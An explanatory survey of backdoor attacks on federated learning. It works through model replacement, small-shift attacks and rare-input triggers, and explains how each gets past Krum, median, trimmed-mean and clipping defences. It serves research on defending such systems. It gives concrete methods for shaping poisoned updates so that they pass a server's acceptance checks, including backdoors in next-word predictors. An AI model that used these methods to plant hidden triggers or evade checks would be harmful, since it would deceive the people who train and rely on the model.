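# Backdoor attacks on federated learning and why statistical anomaly defences fail against adaptive attackers

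## Federated learning and the backdoor threat

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people who hold them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data for keyboards and photo apps but is also private. The phones, called clients, do the training and send a central server only their changes to the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how the model behaves.

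The server cannot verify how a client computed the update it sends, so an attacker who controls a client can send an update designed to plant a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves as the attacker chose on inputs that contain a particular feature, called the trigger, and handles all other inputs normally. Defenders have mostly looked for updates with unusual numerical properties, and attackers have adapted by making their updates resemble those of honest clients.

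### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data, typically for a few passes.
3. Each client returns an update, meaning the parameters after training minus the parameters it received.
4. The server turns the updates into the next shared model by some aggregation rule.

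The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging. If $w_t$ stands for the model's parameters in round $t$, and $u_i$ for the update from client $i$ of the $n$ clients taking part, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

Some systems also multiply the average by a constant, the server's learning rate.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 in a round with 20 clients. Nineteen honest clients each return +0.02, and the twentieth, which an attacker controls, returns −0.10. The updates sum to 0.28 and average 0.014, so the parameter moves to 0.514 instead of the 0.520 it would reach if every client were honest. The attacker's update is five times the size of an honest one but lowers the result by only 0.006. To make the parameter fall by 0.10, the attacker would have to send −2.38, over a hundred times the size of an honest update, so size is an obvious thing to check.

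McMahan's original rule gave more weight to clients with more data. Security research usually weights all clients equally, because clients report their own data counts and a malicious client could exaggerate, as *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out. Under McMahan's rule, if nineteen clients truthfully report 500 examples each and the twentieth claims 9,500, the twentieth gets half the total weight.

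Averaging parameters does not obviously produce a working model. McMahan and colleagues got a bad result when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values. When both networks started from the same values, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Clients in a federated round all start from the same model, which is the condition under which averaging worked.

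### Backdoors, triggers and other poisoning

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) defines a backdoor in a classifier $f$ using a target label $y_t$ and a set $X^*$ of inputs with the trigger. The attacker wants $f(x) = y_t$ for every $x$ in $X^*$, with no loss of performance on other inputs.

Some triggers are added to the input. The usual example is a white square in the corner of a photograph. The model labels any photograph with the square as "bird" and classifies the rest correctly. Other triggers occur naturally in the input. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier trained to label green cars as birds, and a next-word predictor trained to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with a word the attacker picked.

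"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" treats natural triggers, such as a car's green paint, as more serious than patches added to an image. An attacker who can edit a picture before the model processes it could often fool a clean model with a carefully computed distortion, so a patch backdoor adds little to that attacker's power. A natural trigger needs no editing, and innocent users will set it off. Patches remain common in experiments because any test image can carry one, whereas CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes that most of these studies use, contains only 30 green cars.

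Backdoors differ from untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the whole model to perform badly. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, argue that backdoors carry the greater risk because they are harder to notice. Untargeted poisoning shows up as a drop in accuracy the next time the model is tested.

An attacker can poison the data or the model. In data poisoning, the attacker adds triggered examples with false labels to a client's dataset and runs the prescribed training program unchanged. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training or its result, for example by changing the learning rate, adding a term to the loss, or scaling the finished update. Attackers usually combine the two, since a manipulated model still has to learn the backdoor from some examples. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan's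 model-poisoning attacker needed 1% of the clients to reach the backdoor accuracy that data poisoning alone reached with 20%.

### What the server can and cannot check

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because test sets contain few triggered inputs or none. If a test set of 10,000 images includes ten green cars, misclassifying all ten lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from the normal variation between rounds. A backdoor triggered by a patch does not lower test accuracy, because no test image contains the patch. *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) concludes that test accuracy alone cannot separate a backdoored model from a clean one. Defenders cannot test for the trigger directly because only the attacker knows what it is.

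In plain federated learning, the server holds every client's update. It can measure the update, compare it with the others, or add it to the current model and run the result on whatever inputs are available. It cannot see the client's data or the training that produced the update. Some defences assume that the server also has a small set of clean examples. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives it 2,000 images, 4% of the training data, which might come from public sources or volunteers. Dao and colleagues reject such assumptions as contrary to the privacy guarantees that motivate federated learning, and test every defence without clean data.

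Privacy protections can also prevent the server from seeing individual updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, note that in common word-prediction networks certain parameters change only if the user typed a certain word, so the update effectively lists the words the user recently typed. They propose secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 3 and 5 and agree on 7, the server receives 10 and −2, which still sum to 8. The server can average the updates using only their sum, but checking individual updates requires more information, and deployed systems have to deal with this conflict.

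### Three numbers most checks use

An acceptance check is any test the server uses to decide whether to aggregate an update, give it less weight or reject it. A statistical anomaly defence bases this check on numerical properties of the updates, and three such properties are used very often. An update is a list of numbers, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow.

- The Euclidean norm is the arrow's length: $\|u\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots}$. The update (3, 4) has norm 5.
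- The distance between two updates is the norm of their difference, $\|u - v\|$.
- The cosine similarity, $\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$, compares directions and ignores length. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Comparing three other updates with (3, 4) gives:

| Update | Norm | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) |
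| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | 10 | −1 |

A norm check would pass (−3, −4), which exactly cancels (3, 4). A cosine check would pass (6, 8), or a vector in the same direction a thousand times as long. It seems natural to use all three.

In a simplified example with two parameters, an honest update is (10, 0) and a malicious one is (10, 1), where the second coordinate carries the backdoor. Real backdoors spread over many parameters. The honest update has a norm of 10 and the malicious one 10.05, the distance between them is 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.995. Whether any of these numbers looks suspicious depends on how much honest updates differ from each other.

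### Why honest updates differ

Clients' updates differ a great deal because clients hold different kinds of data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are drawn at random from the same pool. Federated data are almost always non-IID. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, categorizes the ways this happens. Clients may have different labels, as with pictures of kangaroos, which come mostly from Australia. The same label may look different, as when parked cars are covered in snow in some places. People may write the same words with different strokes or attach different sentiments to the same sentence, and some clients have far more data than others.

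Each client's training fits the model to that client's data, so the updates point in different directions. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by dividing MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, so that most of the 100 clients had only two of the ten digits. Federated averaging still reached 99% accuracy, but it took over 200 rounds, compared with about 20 under the same settings when each client had a random mixture of digits.

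The central difficulty for a defender is that an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest participant with unusual data. Learning from such participants is a large part of the reason for using federated learning. A strict anomaly threshold excludes their updates, while a loose one leaves room for the backdoor.

Experimenters usually produce non-IID data by splitting a standard dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, which divides it randomly into uneven shares. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter, α, make the shares less even. *DOPA* (2025) treats 0.9 as mild and 0.1 as extreme. Dao and colleagues found 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the papers they compared, so two defences with similar published scores may have been tested under quite different conditions. Krauß and Dmitrienko also consider whether all clients have the same mixture of data, which α does not show. If they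 do, honest updates resemble each other even when the mixture is lopsided, and an attacker stands out. Honest updates scatter only when the mixture varies from client to client, and Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that this harder case is the realistic one.

### Measuring attacks and filters

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs classified as the target}}{\text{all triggered inputs}} .$$

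Clean accuracy, also called main task accuracy or benign accuracy, is the share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right. An attack needs a high success rate on backdoored inputs, but it also needs high clean accuracy because developers are unlikely to deploy a model that performs poorly on ordinary inputs.

A success rate of 10% can mean that the attack failed. If the target is "bird" and a tenth of the triggered pictures really show birds, a clean model will label those pictures correctly, and they will count as successes. *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (2021) therefore gives the share of target-class inputs as the lowest rate an ideal defence can reach, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues interpret a 10% result on CIFAR-10 as no backdoor. Other papers exclude target-class inputs from the count. Fenaux and colleagues presumably do, since they report rates of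 3% to 4% on the same ten classes.

Triggers that the attacker has optimised against the model succeed even more often before any poisoning. Dao and colleagues measured success of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 with one such trigger, so part of what looks like a backdoor in those experiments is an ordinary weakness of the clean model. The success rate also varies during an attack. Under one aggregation rule in their tests, a simple patch attack averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack but had reached 100% at some point.

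A filter's true positive rate is the share of malicious updates it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of honest updates it rejects. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious and the filter rejects 6 updates, 3 of them malicious. Its true positive rate is 3/4, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 3/16, or about 19%. The filter has also increased the weight of the remaining malicious update, which is now one of 14 instead of one of 20.

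False positives matter most in rounds with no attacker. If an attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and the server picks 10 clients at random each round, about a third of rounds contain no malicious client. In those rounds, a filter that always rejects the few most unusual updates will reject only honest ones.

### What the attacker may have

Every claim that a defence works depends on what its authors allowed the attacker. The usual limit is that attackers make up less than half of the clients in a round, since beyond that the "normal" updates are the malicious ones. Below that limit, assumptions vary widely:

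| | Malicious clients | Knows the defence | Knows the honest updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | One or a few, under 1% in the main results | Yes | No |
| Dao and colleagues | 10% of all clients | No | No |
| Krauß and Dmitrienko | Any minority in a round | Yes, including the server's code | Estimates them by training honestly first |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Up to 8 of 20 | Yes, including its settings | Yes, exactly, before sending its own |

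Malicious clients may also collude by sharing triggers, data and updates, but they cannot count on acting together because the server randomly chooses who takes part in each round. Dao and colleagues retested an attack that divides one trigger among several clients. When the server picked the attackers at random instead of all in the same round, the divided trigger did worse than an ordinary fixed patch, reversing the original paper's result.

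The attacker also gets feedback, because the server sends the current model to each malicious client it selects, and the attacker can test whether the backdoor is in it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know how many clients there are can use this feedback to find out how strong an update has to be. An adaptive attacker is one who uses knowledge of the defence, or feedback of this kind, to shape updates that pass it.

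Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who can read every honest update before submitting their own. Nobody expects a real attacker to have this access, but they justify the assumption by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume the strongest opponent they can describe because a scheme that survives it will survive weaker ones. However, a defence that fails against such an attacker may still hold against someone with a few hijacked phones.

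## 2017 to 2020: the first backdoors and the first limits on updates

The first rules for limiting one participant's influence on a shared model came from research on unreliable computers. A company that trains a large model often splits the work among many machines, called workers, each of which computes an update from part of the data. Some workers crash, miscalculate or send corrupted numbers. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine may send anything, including the most damaging message possible. A rule that tolerates Byzantine faults should therefore, in principle, also tolerate a deliberate attacker.

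### Rules built for faulty machines

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging does not tolerate even one Byzantine worker. Suppose worker $n$ knows the other updates and wants the average to equal some vector $U$. It only has to send

$$u_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i ,$$

and the average comes out as exactly $U$. Unequal weights don't help, unless the server happens to give the faulty worker a weight of zero.

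An obvious repair, adopting the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, works against one attacker but not two. One attacker sends an enormous update, which drags the group's average far from the honest workers' updates, and the other sends that average. No other point has a smaller total squared distance to the group, so the server adopts the second attacker's update.

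Blanchard and colleagues therefore left distant updates out of the calculation. Their rule is called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious and gives update $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|u_i - u_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $u_i$. It adopts the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, which allows up to 8 attackers among 20 clients. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates.

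*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which handle each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) lists some practical advantages of the median over Krum: the server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of workers rather than to its square.

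Suppose five workers send 8, 10, 11, 14 and 50 for a single parameter, and the server expects at most one attacker. Krum then scores each value by its distance from its two nearest neighbours.

| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average | 18.6 |
| Krum | 10 |
| Median | 11 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut from each end | 11.7 |

The value 10 has a Krum score of 5, while 50 scores 2,817. All three robust rules ignore the 50. If the attacker sends 10.5 instead, that value scores 0.5, the lowest of the five, so the server adopts it.

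Early work paid little attention to attackers whose updates stay close to the honest ones, because it assumed that bad updates lie far from good ones. Blanchard and colleagues model honest updates as independent draws from one distribution, centred on the direction that improves the model fastest. An attacker who wants to ruin training has to pull the result away from that centre. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the experiments in this literature had faulty workers send random or negated parameters. Backdoor attackers want the model to work well on ordinary inputs, so they have little reason to send updates far from the honest ones.

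Federated data also break the assumption that honest updates come from one distribution. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor with no attacker present, its accuracy was 16.2% with median-based aggregation and 19.3% with averaging. The median discards whatever only a minority of clients contribute, which in federated learning includes a lot of legitimate information.

### Model replacement

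Bagdasaryan's attack turns Blanchard's proof about averaging into a method for planting a backdoor. The attacker trains a complete backdoored model $X$, starting from the current model $w_t$. Call the difference $v = X - w_t$. If the attacker simply sent $v$, averaging over $n$ clients would shrink it to $v/n$, so the attacker sends $nv$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(nv + \sum_{\text{honest}} u_i\Big) = X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}} u_i .$$

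The next shared model is the attacker's model plus the combined effect of the honest clients' updates. Near the end of training that effect is small, because honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and partly cancel each other out.

With 20 clients the factor is 20. In the earlier one-parameter example, nineteen honest clients each sent +0.02 and the attacker wanted the parameter to fall by 0.10. The attacker had to send −2.38, which is 20 × −0.10 plus −0.38 to cancel the honest updates. Real attackers usually can't see the honest updates, so they leave out the second term and accept a slightly inexact result.

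If $v$ is about as long as an honest update, the attacker's submission is 20 times as long and will exceed any reasonable limit on length. An attacker who uses a factor below 20 replaces the model only partly but can still plant a usable backdoor. Malicious clients in the same round can also split the change. For example, four clients can each send a quarter of it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also propose a more general way to avoid looking unusual. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. The attacker minimises a loss with an added penalty:

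$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ano}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on a mixture of ordinary examples and triggered examples with the attacker's labels. $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures the quantity used in the server's acceptance check, such as the distance from the current model or one minus the cosine similarity with it. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. An attacker who knows the check can include it in $L_{\text{ano}}$ and train the model to learn the backdoor and pass the check.

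This can work because a large network has many more parameters than its task requires, so many different parameter settings give almost the same predictions on ordinary inputs. Some of these settings also contain the backdoor, and the penalty steers training towards the ones that look normal. An attacker can therefore change an update's length and keep the backdoor, even though unusual lengths often accompany backdoors.

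If the server checks only an update's length, the attacker can train without the penalty and then rescale the update to the maximum permitted length. Hiding the maximum does not help much. To keep most honest updates, the server must set the limit near the top of their range, which the attacker can estimate by training a few models honestly.

### What the attack achieved

In the image experiments, 100 clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, with 10 clients in each round. The triggers were green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of vertically striped walls. One malicious client in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing clean accuracy. The rate then declined gradually as honest training continued. Poisoning the data without scaling the update failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

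These figures come from tests on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out images per trigger, so "almost 100%" is weak evidence about other green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also gave the attacker every training image with the trigger, so honest clients had none. They report that the attack still succeeds when honest clients have similar images, but the backdoor fades faster.

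The word-prediction experiments used posts from about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. One client in one round was again enough to insert a backdoor, and even a weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. An attacker controlling 8 of 80,000 participants reached an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more participants to match that, but the paper gives inconsistent figures of 400 in its introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results.

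The word backdoors lasted because about 94% of that model's parameters represent individual words, and a client's training changes only the parameters for words in that client's own text. If a trigger sentence is rare, honest clients seldom change the parameters that carry it. The stage of training also mattered. Backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds, when honest clients were still making large changes in common directions, soon disappeared, while those inserted in late rounds lasted a long time.

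Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried several checks against the attack, using the text model:

- Five malicious clients among 100 split the change between them, and each sent an update of ordinary length. The success rate was 50%.
- A check on cosine similarity with the current model caught plain scaling more easily than the penalised loss, which achieved a higher success rate while staying closer to the current model.
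- Cosine similarity between the clients' updates did not expose the attacker. Honest updates were nearly at right angles to each other, and scaling doesn't change an update's direction.

Testing the accuracy of each client's model worked no better on images. Over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 honest clients submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing, because their data covered the classes so unevenly.

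Krum made the attack easier because it adopts one client's update whole. If the attacker's update is chosen, it isn't averaged with the others, so the attacker has no reason to scale it up. In a round with 1,000 clients, honest updates were widely scattered, and a tiny group of attackers who submitted models close to the current one had a high probability of having one chosen.

Later in 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a related attack in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. According to Bagdasaryan, who proposed a rival attack, it increases the learning rate on the backdoor examples, targets a single randomly chosen image, and requires the attacker to participate in every round because the model quickly loses the backdoor.

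### "A Little Is Enough"

Model replacement relied on non-IID data to hide the malicious update. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the robust rules fail even in the setting they were designed for, where all workers draw data from the same pool and their updates resemble each other. The attacker changes many parameters by small amounts, each well within the range of variation among honest updates.

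Some arithmetic shows why there is room for this. Take a model with 10 million parameters, and suppose honest clients' values for each parameter scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.001, independently of each other. A typical honest update lies at a distance of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000} \times 0.001 \approx 3.2$$

from the mean. With so many parameters the large and small deviations balance out, and practically every honest update lies at almost exactly this distance. None lies near the mean.

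Suppose instead that 4 of 20 clients are malicious and all send the same update, which is the mean with every parameter shifted up or down, as the backdoor requires, by half the honest spread. Their distance from the mean is $\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000} \times 0.0005$, or about 1.6. This is half the distance of the honest updates, so a server that rejects the most distant updates will reject honest clients.

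Krum does no better. The squared distance is 20 between two honest updates, 12.5 between an honest and a malicious one, and 0 between two malicious ones. With $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 14 nearest neighbours. A malicious update scores 11 × 12.5 = 137.5, and an honest one scores 4 × 12.5 + 10 × 20 = 250. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it always selects a malicious one.

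Under plain averaging, the attackers move the model by 4/20 of their shift each round, or about 0.32. If they push in the same direction for 100 rounds, they move it by about 32. The random scatter of the 16 honest clients moves the model further in any one round, by about 0.63, but in a different direction each time. These steps partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds and is about 6 after 100 rounds.

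The robust rules increase the attackers' influence. If honest values follow a bell curve, the median moves by about a quarter of the honest spread in each parameter, against a tenth for the average:

| Rule | Attackers' effect in one round | After 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.32 | 32 |
| Median | about 0.8 | about 80 |
| Krum | 1.6 | 160 |

Averaging dilutes a malicious update that differs only slightly from the honest ones, whereas Krum applies that update in full if it selects it. Averaging is the weaker defence against large deviations, because they can move the average any distance, while the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as those values form a majority.

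The example favours the attackers by assuming that they know the honest mean and that honest training never counteracts the shift. If the shift damaged ordinary predictions, honest clients would correct it in the next round. But a backdoor shift mostly affects inputs that honest clients don't have, so they have little to correct. Real parameters also vary together, so the distances would differ in practice.

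Honest clients' updates scatter by only 0.001 along any single direction, but by 3.2 in total across all 10 million directions. A server given the backdoor's direction could immediately detect a shift of 1.6 along it. The overall distance hides that shift because it also includes the harmless variation in every other direction.

The published guarantees weaken with dimension in the same way. Blanchard's proof requires the true update to be longer than the honest scatter by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$, which is about 9.5 for 4 attackers among 20 clients. In this example, the proof therefore applies only if the true update is longer than about 30. For the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that the worst-case error exceeds the best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ if the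 only thing known about honest updates is a limit on how much they vary in any direction. With 10 million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 3,200. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) had already described both rules as performing well only in low dimensions.

### Testing small shifts

Baruch and colleagues estimate the honest workers' mean and spread from the malicious workers' own data, which is possible because all workers draw from the same pool. They then calculate how far from the mean the attackers can set their values and still control the median. If 24 of 50 workers are malicious, the attackers need two honest workers with values at least as high as theirs to form a majority. By their calculation, two of the 50 should lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean by chance, so the attackers can all send a value that high and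 expect to determine the median.

Their backdoor attack used much smaller changes, at most a fifth of a standard deviation per parameter. The attacker trains with a penalty for leaving that range, then clips any parameter still outside it to the nearest limit. The experiments had 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image. Besides Krum and the trimmed mean, they tested Bulyan, a 2018 rule that uses Krum repeatedly to choose a group of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of the group. Its inventors wanted to fix a weakness in Krum, which could accept an update with a huge change to one parameter if the others looked normal.

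| Rule | Success rate, MNIST | Success rate, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, MNIST | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, no attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |

Plain averaging resisted the attack best, as expected from the arithmetic, but the attack's success rate under averaging rose to 100% when Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes on MNIST. They also suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could use one worker for a conventional attack on averaging and the rest for small shifts.

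The CIFAR-10 results are less convincing than those on MNIST. Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, which a developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice. The robust rules themselves may have caused some of this drop, but the backdoor results include no run of Krum or Bulyan without an attack to compare against. The network was also weak, with 59.6% accuracy even without an attack, and 24% is a large share of attackers for a system with millions of phones. Still, the experiment refutes the assumption that a harmful update must be far from the honest ones, even with IID data, where the robust rules should work best. Fenaux and colleagues later broke 13 defences, including Krum, with at most 4 malicious clients out of 20.

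### Limiting length without judging anyone

Norm clipping avoids deciding who is malicious. The server shortens every update that exceeds a maximum length $M$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$\text{clip}(u) = \frac{u}{\max(1, \|u\|/M)} .$$

With $M = 3$, clipping shrinks an update of length 12 to length 3 without changing its direction, and leaves an update of length 2 unchanged. Model replacement depends on sending an update many times longer than an honest one, and clipping removes the extra length. The server can also add a little random noise to the result to try to blur the small changes that carry the backdoor. Clipping followed by noise comes from differential privacy, a method for limiting what a model reveals about any one person, but privacy requires much more noise than these defences use.

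Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tested the combination on their word predictor. With 1,000 clients in each round, 5% of them malicious, the attack still worked for about half of the ten trigger sentences. Settings strict enough to stop it also substantially reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits grouped by writer. Each of the 3,383 writers was a client, and 30 clients took part in each round. The backdoor made the model read 7s written by chosen writers as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan, they allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

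The attacker also had some advantages in these tests. It knew the maximum length allowed for an update, so it always sent one just within the limit. It trained the backdoored model in stages and, after each stage, pulled it back to within the permitted distance of the current shared model. In the main clipping test, a malicious client took part in every round, which is equivalent to an attacker controlling about 3.3% of all clients.

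In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Sun and colleagues tried limiting the length of updates to 3, 5 and 10. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Divided among 30 clients, a limit of 3 lets the attacker move the model by at most 0.1 in a round. A limit of 5 was not enough, but adding mild noise reduced the backdoor further, again with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

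Even without a defence, the backdoor did much worse with one malicious client every ten rounds, or about 0.33% of clients, than with one in every round. Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack weakens once the share of malicious clients falls below 1%. The attack also became harder as they increased the number of targeted writers from 10 to 50. The model then had to misclassify more styles of 7, and honest clients had more examples to correct it with.

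Sun and colleagues published their success rates only as graphs, but *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and reports the numbers. Without a defence, the backdoor's success rate on EMNIST reached about 88% after 300 rounds. Clipping updates to a limit of 5 and adding mild noise reduced it to 16%, with ordinary accuracy still around 90%. Text was harder to protect. On Reddit comments, three different backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with clipping alone. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets classified as positive or negative, the success rate was 43% with clipping and 35% with clipping and noise. The defence evidently works less well on some tasks than on EMNIST, which may explain part of the disagreement with Bagdasaryan.

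Sun and colleagues claimed success only against known attacks. They suggested that an attacker might construct a more harmful update within the same limit, or plan over several rounds. Later researchers used clipping and noise to prove formal guarantees.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied with a different choice of trigger, which they call edge cases. These are natural inputs that are very unlikely to appear in anyone's training or test data. Formally, each input $x$ in the attacker's set has a probability of at most $p$ under the distribution of ordinary data, for some small $p > 0$. They exclude a probability of exactly zero because completely foreign inputs are easier to detect.

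Bagdasaryan's results already hinted that rare triggers need smaller updates. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker had to send an update of length 53.3. With "tastes" instead of "is", a length of 26.7 was enough. "Tastes" appears about 800 times less often in the Reddit data, so the model has learned less about what follows it, and the attacker has less to overwrite.

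Wang and colleagues built five such backdoors. One was meant to make an image classifier label aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines livery as trucks. They downloaded 245 photographs of these planes because CIFAR-10 contains none. Another was meant to make a digit classifier read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. The others involved people in traditional Cretan costume, favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, and sentences about Athens that the model was meant to complete with an unflattering word.

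They compared attackers with different powers. The weaker attacker could only change a client's data and had to run the prescribed training. The stronger one controlled the training and, like Sun's attacker, kept the model within a chosen distance of the current one. The defence tests covered the planes, the digits and the tweets, with one malicious client taking part every ten rounds. The defences were clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, adding mild noise, and a geometric median, which takes the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

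The stronger attacker got past all five defences by adjusting the permitted distance for each one, which had to be smaller for Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median than for clipping. The weaker attacker got past clipping and the geometric median, which only slowed the backdoor down. On the plane images it failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because training on the poisoned data produced an unusually large update, but on the tweets it got past Multi-Krum.

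The digit experiments allow a fairly direct comparison with Sun's:

| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients | 3,383, with 30 in each round | 3,383, with 30 in each round |
| Backdoor | 7s by chosen EMNIST writers, read as 1s | 7s from Swedish church records, read as 1s |
| Honest clients have correct examples | Yes | No |
| Malicious client takes part | Every round in the clipping test | Every tenth round |
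| Maximum length | 3 | 2 |
| Result of clipping | Stops the attack | Attack succeeds |

Wang's attacker succeeded with fewer appearances and under a lower limit. The limits aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and the typical lengths of honest updates differ, but the main difference is probably whether the honest clients' training removes the backdoor. In Sun's experiment it does so in every round, and clipping prevents the attacker from adding to the backdoor faster than they remove it. When the backdoor relies on a rare input, as Wang's does, honest training removes little or none of it. Clipping then slows the backdoor's growth without capping it, so an attacker who keeps returning will eventually succeed.

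Wang and colleagues tested this by giving some of the rare images, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these images, but much weaker when they held 90%. The frequency experiments fit the same explanation. Even at attack rates as low as one round in a hundred, the backdoor still took hold if training continued long enough, though it took longer.

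Sun and colleagues showed that clipping, with mild noise where needed, stops attackers who rely on large updates when honest clients have examples that contradict the backdoor. Wang and colleagues showed that this protection does not extend to inputs that only the attacker has, though they do not claim that their attack defeats every possible defence. A backdoor on rare inputs affects few people, which limits its use to an attacker, but Wang and colleagues argue that those few are likely to belong to groups already poorly represented in the training data, such as people with an uncommon style of handwriting.

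Halving the width of the image network's layers made the backdoor harder to plant, as did shrinking the network for tweets, but both smaller networks did worse at their ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that finding a backdoor in a finished model is computationally intractable in the worst case.

They also tested how the robust rules affected honest clients. They gave correctly labelled Southwest photographs to ten honest clients and poisoned ones to the attacker. During training, Krum never selected an update from the attacker or from any of the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum accepted such clients only when several of them happened to appear in the same round. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also excluded this client, and the finished model was poor at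 recognising WOW's planes. With no defence, the model learned to recognise them but also learned the backdoor.

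## 2018 to 2022: detectors that look for unusual updates

Between 2018 and 2022, several groups built detectors that look for a particular trace of an attacker, such as colluding clients sending updates that are too similar, or a client's updates no longer matching its earlier ones. These traces accompany some backdoors, but Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, call them "loosely coupled" with backdoor attacks because an attacker can change them while keeping the backdoor.

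### FoolsGold: attackers who are too alike

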